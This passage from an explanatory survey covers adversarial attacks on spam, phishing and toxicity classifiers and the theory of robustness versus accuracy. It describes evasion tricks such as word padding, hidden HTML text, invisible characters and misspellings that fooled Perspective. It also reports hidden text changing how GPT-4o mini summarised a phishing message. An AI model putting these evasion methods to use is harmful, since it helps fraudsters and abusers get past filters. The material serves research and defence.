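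| Images and limit on the attack | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean difference in clean accuracy from matched models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small change to every pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the total change | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, small change to every pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
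| ImageNet, smaller change to every pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

Only two of the robust models had higher clean accuracy than their matched ordinary models, both by about 0.4 points. The averages are approximate because Bunzel had to use a related design for about half of the models. Leaving those out reduces the CIFAR-100 loss to 14.0 points but changes the other losses by less than one point. The robust and ordinary models also came from different projects, so differences in training may account for some of the loss.

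In the text experiments, adversarial training usually lowered clean accuracy by zero to four points, but this does not show that robustness requires a smaller loss of accuracy for text than for images. An attacker who can alter every pixel can interfere with any detail the classifier relies on, so a robust image classifier may have to ignore some details that are useful on ordinary pictures. A spam filter can ignore odd tokens at the end of an e-mail without losing useful evidence. Text defences that discarded useful evidence did lower accuracy, as when Jorgensen and colleagues' filter ignored all good words. A classifier trained to withstand synonyms, misspellings and added words in any position would probably lose more accuracy than Howe and colleagues' models did, but none of these experiments trained one against all three.

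## What has been observed in deployed text filters

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the texts, ran the attack and usually trained the classifier. Reports from working filters show what spammers, fraudsters and abusive commenters do when money or an audience is at stake. These reports rarely give accuracy under attack, because operators can't easily count the attacks their filters missed. Companies also choose what to publish, and many sell the filters they write about.

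*A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) examines phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, at five companies in the travel business. The companies receive over 60 million e-mails a month, and their filters stop 17%. Employees report about 14,000 of the delivered messages as suspicious, and security staff confirm about 500 of those as malicious. The filters missed these 500, but nobody knows how many other malicious messages went unreported, so the share that gets through can't be calculated.

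### Word-stuffing in 2006

By 2006, companies that made mail filters disagreed publicly about whether adding innocent words to spam helped it get past filters. In a review for the security magazine Virus Bulletin, Graham-Cumming noticed that each company's opinion matched the type of filter it sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters were not Bayesian, said that added words could beat Bayesian filters. Process Software, which had a Bayesian filter, said such tricks had little or no success, though they still appeared very often in spam. After going through the published experiments, including Lowd and Meek's work on good words, Graham-Cumming concluded that the threat was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

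That conclusion is about experiments, and the review doesn't report how much padded spam reached real mailboxes. The trick's popularity among spammers is weak evidence that it worked, because adding words took them almost no effort.

Graham-Cumming also tried an attack on a filter's training data. His test filter retrained itself on every message, using the label it had assigned. He sent it spam messages whose text was a single made-up word, different in each message. Every new word made the known spam words a smaller share of all the words in the filter's spam training data, which lowered their weights. The share of real spam caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. But the attack required 341,700 extra messages, and only 101 of 3,417 real spam messages got through, about one for every 3,400 extra messages.

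Five months later, Graham-Cumming helped to describe an attack on POPFile, his own project's filter, that took much less effort. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes how to exploit the fact that POPFile counted every repetition of a word as new evidence. In one user's filter, the word "one" favoured legitimate mail only slightly, by 53.6% to 46.4%, so each occurrence lowered the spam score by ln(0.536 / 0.464), or about 0.14. The test message had odds of roughly 5,800 to 1 of being spam, a score of 8.7. About 60 repetitions would have cancelled out that score, and the test used 1,000.

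They estimated that a common word chosen at random would get spam past POPFile 50% to 80% of the time, whereas users reported that the filter normally missed less than 1% of spam. They based the estimate on the share of common words that several users' filters associated more with legitimate mail than with spam, and demonstrated the attack on only four spam messages. The filter's developers could stop the attack by limiting how often a word counts or by ignoring nearly neutral words. This fits the verdict of "defeatable", but the flaw had been in a working filter for years, and POPFile's low rate of missed spam had not revealed it.

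### Hidden padding in phishing mail

A block of unrelated words at the end of an advertisement may make recipients suspicious. Senders can avoid this by writing the e-mail in HTML, the language of web pages, and including text that the mail program never displays. A filter that reads the message's source still takes that text into account.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported in January 2025 that it had seen more of this "hidden text salting" in the second half of 2024. In one phishing e-mail whose visible text was in English, hidden French words led Microsoft's filtering service to record the language as French. A filter that applies different rules to different languages could then apply the wrong ones.

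In a later report, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam and other malicious mail than in legitimate mail. The comparison used messages that customers had reclassified, which are not a fair sample of all mail. It also counted hidden tracking images and page layouts for different screen sizes, both common in honest marketing. Talos gives no figure for how often padding gets a message delivered, and describes the effect on filters as underexplored. In a demonstration on one phishing message, rather than an observed evasion, Talos showed that hidden text could change how GPT-4o mini, a small language model, described the message, from a request for action to an attempt to schedule a meeting.

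The volumes reported in 2026 are much larger. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes over a million phishing messages detected since April, most of them promising expiring rewards or gift cards. The messages contained hidden stories and project notes, with harmless words such as "puppy" and "training" meant to outweigh words such as "rewards" and "expires". This is the good-word attack of 2004 with the added words hidden. Barracuda, which sells e-mail protection, says that the padding is now also meant to mislead filters built on language models, and that generative AI lets attackers write different padding for every message. The figure includes only messages Barracuda detected, so it measures how often attackers try the technique, not how often it works.

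Microsoft (2026) gave more detail on a campaign that hid single characters instead of whole paragraphs. The senders offered business loans and put an invisible character inside words such as "funding". The recipient saw the normal word, but a filter looking for it might find two fragments. Microsoft's detection rule for such characters matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, the day before the senders adopted the trick, and more than 1.3 million on February 9. Daily matches peaked at 2.37 million on February 26. Volumes stayed high for about three months, with pauses at weekends.

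The trick seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's filter. The filter flagged over 99% of the messages through layers that did not need to detect the invisible characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation, the links and the look of the displayed page. At the February peak, the rest could still have amounted to as many as 23,700 messages a day, and Microsoft doesn't say how many reached an inbox. A filter can also treat the characters themselves as a sign of spam, because they hardly ever occur in ordinary mail except in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales.

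Microsoft found the campaign partly by luck, because the rule that caught the loan offers had been written to look for hidden instructions aimed at AI assistants. The campaign began before it used these characters and continued after it dropped them, so a count based on them misses the earlier and later messages. Microsoft (2021) had already described phishing messages with invisible characters in their keywords, and spammers were breaking up words with visible punctuation by 2004.

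Boulila and colleagues started instead with messages that had already got past the filters. Between January and October 2024, security staff at the five companies confirmed 5,181 reported messages as malicious. At least 270 had a long stretch of blank lines and random text after the fraudulent request. Boulila and colleagues think this padding may have diluted the suspicious content, but they could not inspect the commercial filters, so they could not tell which trick had worked.

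Most of the findings had little to do with word choice. All the messages passed the standard checks on the sender's identity. Half the websites behind the phishing messages had been registered more than about 24 days in advance, probably because filters treat new addresses as suspicious. Of 1,267 messages that tried to collect passwords, 943 led to pages protected by a commercial service that blocks automated visitors, including security scanners. An attacker who relies on these methods may not need to edit the text at all.

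### Gmail's encoder for altered words

Operators can respond to misspellings and odd characters by changing a classifier's encoder, which turns text into the numbers that a neural network works with. Google (2023) described making such a change to Gmail's spam classifier, using an encoder called RETVec. Many encoders use a fixed vocabulary, so an altered word becomes a rare or unknown item. RETVec instead passes the characters of each word through a small network trained on both normal and altered words, so that a misspelled word should get nearly the same numbers as the correct one. Ebrahimi and colleagues had found that misspelled words got very different numbers in an earlier character-level network.

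*RETVec* (2023) reports that its encoder was 10% to 15% more resistant to typing errors and adversarial edits than popular encoders in laboratory tests. Google says that replacing Gmail's old encoder with RETVec raised the spam detection rate by 38%, lowered the false positive rate by 19.4%, and reduced the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%.

These are some of the few published before-and-after figures from a large working filter, but they are hard to interpret because Google did not publish the underlying rates. A detection rate can rise by 38% only if it starts below 72.5%, since 72.5% × 1.38 is about 100%. Gmail as a whole surely caught more spam than that. The figure may describe one classifier working on mail that other layers had let through, or Google may have calculated it differently, so the number of extra spam messages caught is unknown.

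Several defences tested in laboratories made classifiers somewhat worse on ordinary texts, but with RETVec, Gmail's classifier caught more spam and blocked less legitimate mail. This may be because legitimate senders also misspell words, so an encoder that copes with misspellings helps classify both kinds of mail. Google did not report whether spammers later found edits that worked against RETVec.

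### Outside tests of Perspective

Mail providers rarely let outsiders test their filters, but anyone could test Perspective, a comment-scoring service from Google and its sister company Jigsaw, from its launch in February 2017. Users could type a comment into a public website and see a score for how "toxic" it was, meaning how likely it was to make someone leave a discussion.

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested Google's Perspective API on February 24, 2017, within weeks of its launch (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). They took nine insulting comments from Perspective's website and misspelled the offensive words or broke them up with dots or spaces. In a separate version of each comment, they added "not", which turns most of the insults into denials. The table gives the toxicity scores for three of the comments and the average for all nine.

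| Comment | Original | Misspelled or broken up | With "not" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% | 83% |
| "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" | 91% | 11% | 84% |
| "If they voted for Hilary they are idiots" | 90% | 12% | 81% |
| Average of nine comments | 85% | 14% | 76% |

The misspelled comments are clearly as insulting as the originals, even without human raters to confirm it, so their low scores are errors. Nine comments are too few to estimate an attack success rate, and the researchers kept trying edits until the score fell. But they did not search for the best edit, and a misspelling that worked in one comment tended to work in others. An abusive commenter could therefore reuse a list of altered words, much as a spammer reuses good words.

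Adding "not" to an insult causes a different kind of error, because the edit changes the correct label but the classifier still labels the comment as abusive. This doesn't help someone who wants to post abuse, but a comment that defends another person against an insult may be flagged.

Later tests found some improvements and some old problems. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) judged that Perspective had improved greatly in three years, but focused mainly on false alarms on comments that mention race, religion or gender. Jigsaw's most direct response to misspellings came in December 2021. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a model that reads text byte by byte, roughly one character at a time, and needs no vocabulary. They compared it with other models on English comments in which a program had replaced up to half the letters with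 look-alikes. All the models scored about the same on unaltered comments, so clean performance again did not predict how they would differ on altered ones. The new model did best at every level of alteration, although its score also fell as more letters changed. Extra training on comments with 30% of their letters altered brought its score back to the original level.

Random replacements are a milder test than a search for the most damaging ones. Jigsaw also launched the new model only for ten additional languages. The existing models continued to score comments in English, the language of the 2017 test, though Lees and colleagues planned to move the remaining languages to the new model eventually.

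*Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, January 2023) tested Perspective on a new set of adversarial comments and found "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) report that Perspective still gave high toxicity scores to insults preceded by "not". They propose an extra program that finds the negated part of a comment and reverses its score, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1. An abuser might be able to exploit that rule with a phrase such as "not just an idiot", which contains a negation but is still an insult.

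Publishers could combine the score with human review. The New York Times planned to use Perspective to flag comments for its human moderators, and Google advised against fully automatic moderation because the models make too many errors, according to documentation quoted by Alexiou and Mertoguno. Moderators could still miss a misspelled insult if they looked only at flagged comments.

Outsiders will soon be unable to repeat any of these tests. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective API will close after December 31, 2026, because demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the API had become the usual measure of toxicity in research, including research on language models.

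### Whether real attackers search for edits

The tricks in these reports are simple compared with HotFlip or TextFooler. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that this is typical because attackers run a business and choose the cheapest method that works, which is usually guessing rather than computing. They think this is why companies have not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. Their three supporting cases concern phishing websites and spam on a social network, as well as the text classifiers inside such systems.

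In the first case, a security company gave the researchers data from its phishing-website detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these differed from anything in the training data. Among a small number of the others, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades and no sign that the attackers had used gradients. But they looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about, so the sample excluded any phishing page that it had confidently classified as harmless.

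The second case is Facebook's spam detection, which has four layers. The early layers block attacks made in bulk, including the repeated queries that many laboratory attacks need, and few items reach the deep learning model at the end. The verdict is also delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which edit worked. TextFooler needed an average of 827 queries per Yelp review, and Facebook would probably block an account before it finished posting 827 versions of one advertisement.

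In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Query counts, which researchers usually use to measure an attacker's effort, therefore leave out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three of them gave a cost in dollars.

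The evidence that attackers commonly use simple tricks is stronger than the evidence that they never compute gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot prove the second claim. A finished message does not show whether its author found a good word by guessing, sending a thousand queries or computing a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) adds that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best, which is much the same attack but less efficient. Lowd and Meek's query attacks and TextFooler do not use gradients either.

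The laboratory results overestimate how much spam will reach users. They usually test one classifier that answers every query, while a working mail filter also checks the sender and the links and may cut off anyone who sends too many messages. Microsoft's figure of over 99% shows how much those other layers can catch. The laboratory results are still good measurements of the classifier itself. A few misspellings were enough to defeat Perspective when outsiders could query it directly.

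Much of the research has also tested edits that attackers have little reason to use. None of these operators reports a campaign built on carefully chosen synonyms. The common edits change the text the filter processes but not what the recipient sees, so they avoid the loss of meaning and naturalness that human raters found in many synonym attacks. A classifier could withstand every synonym in TextFooler's lists and still fail on a message with a hidden paragraph. Operators can fix much of that weakness without making the classifier more robust, by deleting invisible characters or running the filter on an image of the displayed message.

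If they do, the simple tricks will stop working and attackers may have to change the visible text. This has become cheaper. In experiments by Sultana and colleagues, language models rewrote a text to fool GPT-4o for about seven cents. Rewriting a million messages separately would cost $70,000 at that rate, which is a lot for bulk spam. But almost half of the malicious messages that employees reported to the five companies Boulila studied contained no link or other web content, and typically came from someone trying to start a conversation, for instance about an unpaid bill. A fraudster writing to one accounts department could easily afford seven cents, but would still need a filter to test the wording on.

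## Mathematical explanations of the gap

Spammers and abusive commenters have got past classifiers with tricks that took little skill, so the errors they exploit can't be rare or well hidden. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's robust error, which is 1 minus its robust accuracy, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

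Natural error is the share of unmodified inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an allowed change can push across the boundary between classes, and it equals the gap between clean and robust accuracy. On short film reviews, BERT had a natural error of 14.0%, and attacks with TextFooler showed that its boundary error was at least 74.5%, assuming every edited review kept its class. Theorists disagree about why boundary error is so large. Most of their work concerns images, or lists of numbers that can change by tiny amounts, so each explanation must be checked separately for text.

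### The attacker moves second

One explanation needs no assumptions about the data. Clean accuracy is an average over fixed texts, but an attacker searches for the worst allowed edit of each text after the classifier is fixed, so high clean accuracy does not guarantee any minimum accuracy under attack. Suppose a developer adds a rule to a good spam filter that passes any message containing the string "qzxv". No test message contains the string, so clean accuracy does not change, but a spammer who can add one word can now get any message through. Trained filters with equal clean accuracy can also differ in robustness, though less dramatically. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a 2014 comparison in which logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were equally accurate on unedited mail, but logistic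 regression held up better against the strongest good words.

Attackers can also turn a low average error into a high worst-case error by trying many edited versions of a message. If each version has an independent 1% chance of fooling the filter, an attacker who tries 500 has a 99.3% chance of finding one that works.

The order of moves matters because the second player can respond to the first. Suppose a filter can ignore either "meeting" or "thesis" but not both, and a spammer can add only one of them. If the defender chooses first, the spammer adds the other word and always gets through. If the spammer had to choose first, the defender would ignore that word and always catch the spam. Lowd and Meek's retrained filters had the same advantage, since they faced word lists that were already fixed. In general,

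lowest worst-case error if the defender moves first ≥ highest error the attacker can force by moving first.

The two sides can be equal, though. For example, a filter that could ignore both words would be safe in either order. The order of play therefore explains why clean accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness, in text or images, but not why trained classifiers do so badly under attack.

Any guarantee has to cover the worst case within a stated limit on changes to the input. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a language model's vulnerability is at most 1 minus its robustness, but only for attacks that stay within a fixed distance of the original input. The theorem doesn't cover prompt injections, just as a certificate for synonym substitutions doesn't cover the insertion of a hidden paragraph.

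### Many weak signals

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple problem in which any classifier with high clean accuracy has low robust accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 0.95. Each of d weak features has a mean of η × y and a standard deviation of 1.

With 400 weak features and η = 0.2, each feature alone has the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging them cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 1/√400 = 0.05, so the mean of 0.2 is four standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average is right 99.997% of the time. An attacker could then shift every feature against the label by the same small amount.

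| Shift in each feature | Average of the weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.997% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 0.003% | 95% |

A shift of 0.4 is less than half the ordinary noise in a single weak feature, but it moves the average from 0.2 to −0.2. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so the same shift can't change its sign.

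A cleverer classifier cannot escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the attacker can shift each feature by 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p).

When p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy.

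Counting examples shows where the 19 comes from. Among 10,000 unmodified examples, the strong feature is wrong in about 500, while the weak features still favour the right class. By reversing the weak features of the other 9,500, the attacker creates the same kind of conflict, but here the strong feature is right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 errors, so it can follow the strong feature in at most 100 of the 500 natural conflicts, or 20%. Because it can't distinguish natural conflicts from attacked ones, it is also right on at most 20% of the 9,500 attacked examples, or 1,900. It gets the remaining 500 wrong, because all their features now point to the wrong class, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

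More data would not help, since the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the exact probabilities, but the training objective does matter. For the numbers used here, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a support vector machine trained in the ordinary way has over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. Training on worst-case shifts gives 95% on both. Clean accuracy falls by almost five points because the robust classifier must ignore evidence that is useful on unmodified data.

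### Changing a few words instead of every feature

A naive Bayes filter also adds up many pieces of evidence, so it looks like a good match for this model. But a spammer usually changes a few words completely, while the attacker in the model changes every feature slightly. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, call these sparse and dense attacks. For a classifier that adds up weights, the difference is easy to calculate:

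damage from shifting every feature by ε = ε × sum of the absolute weights

damage from adding or removing k words ≤ k × largest absolute weight.

A defender facing a dense attack should drop weak features to keep the sum of the absolute weights small. Against a sparse attack, the largest weight matters instead, so the defender should keep it small by spreading the weight evenly over many features.

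Adapting the weak-feature model to words shows how much this matters. Suppose there are 400 present-or-absent words, and each independently points to the right class 60% of the time. A filter that weights them equally has over 99.99% clean accuracy. If an attacker reverses 20 of the words, the filter is still right about 98% of the time. About 40 reversals reduce its accuracy to 50%, and 60 reduce it to 2%. The strong feature was the safe choice against small shifts, but it is now the worst choice if it depends on one word, because a single edit reverses it.

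Demontis and colleagues tested this reasoning on a public collection of about 75,000 e-mails from 2007. They represented each message using a vocabulary of 200 words, then trained on 500 messages and tested on another 500. The attacker knew every weight and could add or remove words. The support vector machine trained to limit its largest weight lost performance most slowly as the number of changed words grew. The attack was recomputed for each classifier, so this is better evidence than a test with an old word list, although the vocabulary was tiny.

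The good-word results therefore suggest that uneven weights explain the gap better than many weak signals do. Lowd and Meek's more accurate filter was easier to beat with queries because it had a few extreme weights. Weak signals matter more when the attacker can add words almost freely, as in the single-word attack on POPFile or in phishing mail with hidden padding. Jia and colleagues also studied something close to a dense attack on text, since their attacker could replace every word at once with a near-synonym. Many small changes adding up would explain the very low accuracy they found after ordinary training, but so would a few influential words.

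### Useful features that are easy to change

The weak-feature model is artificial, and real classifiers might fail for other reasons, such as overfitting to accidents in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks on image classifiers exploit patterns that really do predict the class. Their definitions compare a feature f(x), scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, with the label y:

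f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero

f is robustly useful if the average of the lowest y × f(x′) that the attacker can reach is also above zero.

In the example with 400 weak features, the strong feature's average is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A shift of 0.4 lowers it to 0.5, so the feature is robustly useful. The same shift lowers a weak feature's average from 0.2 to −0.2, so that feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not an attacker can reverse it.

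To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues assigned each training image a new target class. They altered the image very slightly until an existing classifier assigned it to that class, then labeled it accordingly. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these apparently mislabeled pictures and tested it on ordinary images with their true labels.

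| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the new one would have learned nothing useful about ordinary images. The fixed-target version is the more convincing test. If every altered dog is labeled "cat", a classifier that learns from visible shapes will mislabel real dogs as cats, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from faint patterns that predict the true class in ordinary images. In the random version, a little visible evidence for the target class can leak into the altered images, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge.

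The experiment shows that some attacks use predictive features, but others may not. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call attacks that don't use them "adversarial bugs". To distinguish the two kinds, the researchers trained four more networks in the same way as the target, but with different random starting values. An altered image that also changes these networks' answers probably uses patterns in the data, while one that fools only the target is probably a bug. Very small changes often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly used shared patterns.

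Crawford and colleagues also made images designed to fool only the target network. After ordinary flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, the network classified these images correctly about 86% of the time, whereas images from a standard attack kept the wrong label chosen by the attacker about 95% of the time. Both kinds of error therefore exist, and a defence against one does not necessarily remove the other.

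Text experiments suggest a similar mixture. Tang and Li's borrowed good words worked against filters of a quite different design, which supports the explanation that models share features. Most of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler altered to fool WordCNN did not fool BERT, which is evidence for weaknesses specific to individual models. But WordCNN and BERT have different designs, whereas Crawford and colleagues compared near-copies, so some of TextFooler's edits may still exploit patterns that similar networks share.

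These features can be easy to understand. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile image features are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. The word "meeting" works the same way in a mail filter. It is more common in legitimate mail, for obvious reasons, but a spammer can type it too. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) attributes the vulnerability to features that a human judge would not need. For example, two detectors for malicious PDF files used clues such as a long comment section, and an earlier attack had evaded both every time.

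A newer explanation looks at how networks store features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the observation that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so activating one partly activates others:

reading of feature j = its own activation + sum of (other activations × their overlap with j).

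If ten unrelated features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising all ten by 1 raises the reading of j by 1, even though j itself has not changed. In ordinary data few features are active at once, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can choose unusual combinations. In small artificial networks, a standard search found attacks that closely matched the theory's predictions. The share of attacks that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more similar.

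Stevinson and colleagues say that this kind of crowding is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. Language models easily meet the condition. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 4,096 dimensions for a vocabulary of over 128,000 tokens. But the attack experiments used artificial data and images, so the explanation is plausible but not established for text.

### The extra data that robustness can need

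Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, the training set may be too small to find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed a problem with d equally informative features. In a simple version, each feature's mean is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the learner does not know which class goes with which sign. Each feature is very noisy, with a standard deviation σ that grows as the fourth root of d.

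A learner with one labeled example can use that example's features as weights, reversing the signs if the label is −1. To classify a new input, the learner multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get a score. The true signals add up while the noise largely cancels, so one example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy. But an attacker who shifts every feature by ε can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, where the noise does not cancel. A large weight that is pure noise helps the attacker as much as an equally large one that reflects a real signal. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each weight from σ to σ / √n.

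The following figures are calculated for 10,000 features, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25.

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | about 47% |
| 2 | over 99.99% | about 92% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | over 99.9% |

Schmidt and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, the number of examples needed for robust accuracy lies between

ε² × √d / log d and ε² × √d.

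With fewer examples than the lower figure, no learning method does much better than guessing under attack. If the number of features grows a hundredfold, robustness requires roughly ten times as many examples, while clean accuracy still requires only one example.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack. The network had enough capacity to be robust on the training set, so it failed mainly because that robustness did not generalise, as the theory suggests.

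The extra examples don't all need labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) train an ordinary classifier on the labeled data, use it to label the rest, and then train a robust classifier on everything. They prove that in the model of Schmidt and colleagues this works with no more labeled examples than clean accuracy requires, provided there are enough unlabeled ones. With 500,000 added images, the method reached 62.5% accuracy under attack and 89.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for an earlier method without them. On pictures of house numbers, replacing the guessed labels with the true ones added at most one point. But ordinary training with the 500,000 extra images gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% under attack, so the extra data improves robustness only if the training also targets it.

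The theorem does not carry over well to text. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every feature is +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any shift smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for robust accuracy. Words are similar, since each is either present or absent, and small shifts do not threaten the classifier. But rounding does not undo a spammer's addition of whole words, and the theorem does not establish how much data is needed to resist it.

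In the text experiments, the kind of training example mattered at least as much as the number. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that extra texts with swapped characters did not make up for a lack of synonym attacks in the training data. Howe and colleagues found that training against attacks that add tokens to the end of a text did not reliably protect models against attacks that add them to the front. Both results suggest that the gap comes more from training data that leaves out some kinds of edits than from too little data.

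### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the conflict in their model might also be unavoidable in real data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether images of different classes are close enough together to make it unavoidable in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier can be accurate and still tolerate changes of up to half the smallest distance between classes.

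| Images | Usual limit on attacks | Smallest distance between classes in the training set | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The distances exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In all four collections, half the distance is greater than the usual limit on how much an attack may change an image.

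They proved that if any two members of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is right on every input and stays right under any change smaller than r. This classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. An input changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, random noise makes the classes overlap, so the theorem doesn't apply.

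This is a strong argument against an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness in these image collections, but it proves only that an accurate and robust classifier exists. The nearest-class rule requires knowing every possible member of each class, but a training set contains only a sample. Yang and colleagues therefore don't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, who ask how much data it takes to find such a classifier. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe a problem in which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile.

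Yang and colleagues blame the gap on current training methods. They tested this by adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. With one robust training method on images of house numbers, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. The two could not both have risen if they were in direct conflict at that point. On CIFAR-10 the benefit was smaller, and accuracy under attack fell slightly with two of the methods. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also supports this view, with a proof that training on additional unlabeled data removes the conflict in a simple regression problem without noise.

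Robust models have improved since then. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack, both well above what Yang and colleagues measured for any robust model. Its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary model. Better methods can evidently reduce the loss of clean accuracy, but nobody has shown that they can eliminate it.

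For text, whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust depends on which edits the attacker may make. "A good film" and "a bad film" differ by one word. If the attacker may replace any word, each can become the other, and no classifier can be accurate and robust on both. If the attacker may make only edits that preserve the label, an accurate and robust classifier exists by definition, because a careful reader's labels don't change under those edits. The separation between the classes is then assumed in the definition of the attack rather than found in the data.

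Adding words can also make classes overlap. For example, when an employee forwards a phishing message to security staff with a line of explanation, the forwarded message is legitimate but consists of phishing text plus added words. A filter that uses only the text can't both pass that message and block a phishing message padded with the same line. Such cases are too rare to explain why filters miss most of the padded spam.

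Experiments on text have given mixed results on whether robustness reduces clean accuracy. Jorgensen and colleagues could make a filter immune to padding by having it ignore good words, but it then caught less spam, which fits the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues describe. Howe and colleagues' classifiers, however, learned to resist appended tokens with little or no loss of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training even improved clean accuracy on images when training data was scarce, because the altered examples discouraged overfitting, but the benefit disappeared as the training set grew. Scarce data may also be why one of Wang and Lin's defences slightly raised BERT's clean accuracy.

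### Measuring distance between texts

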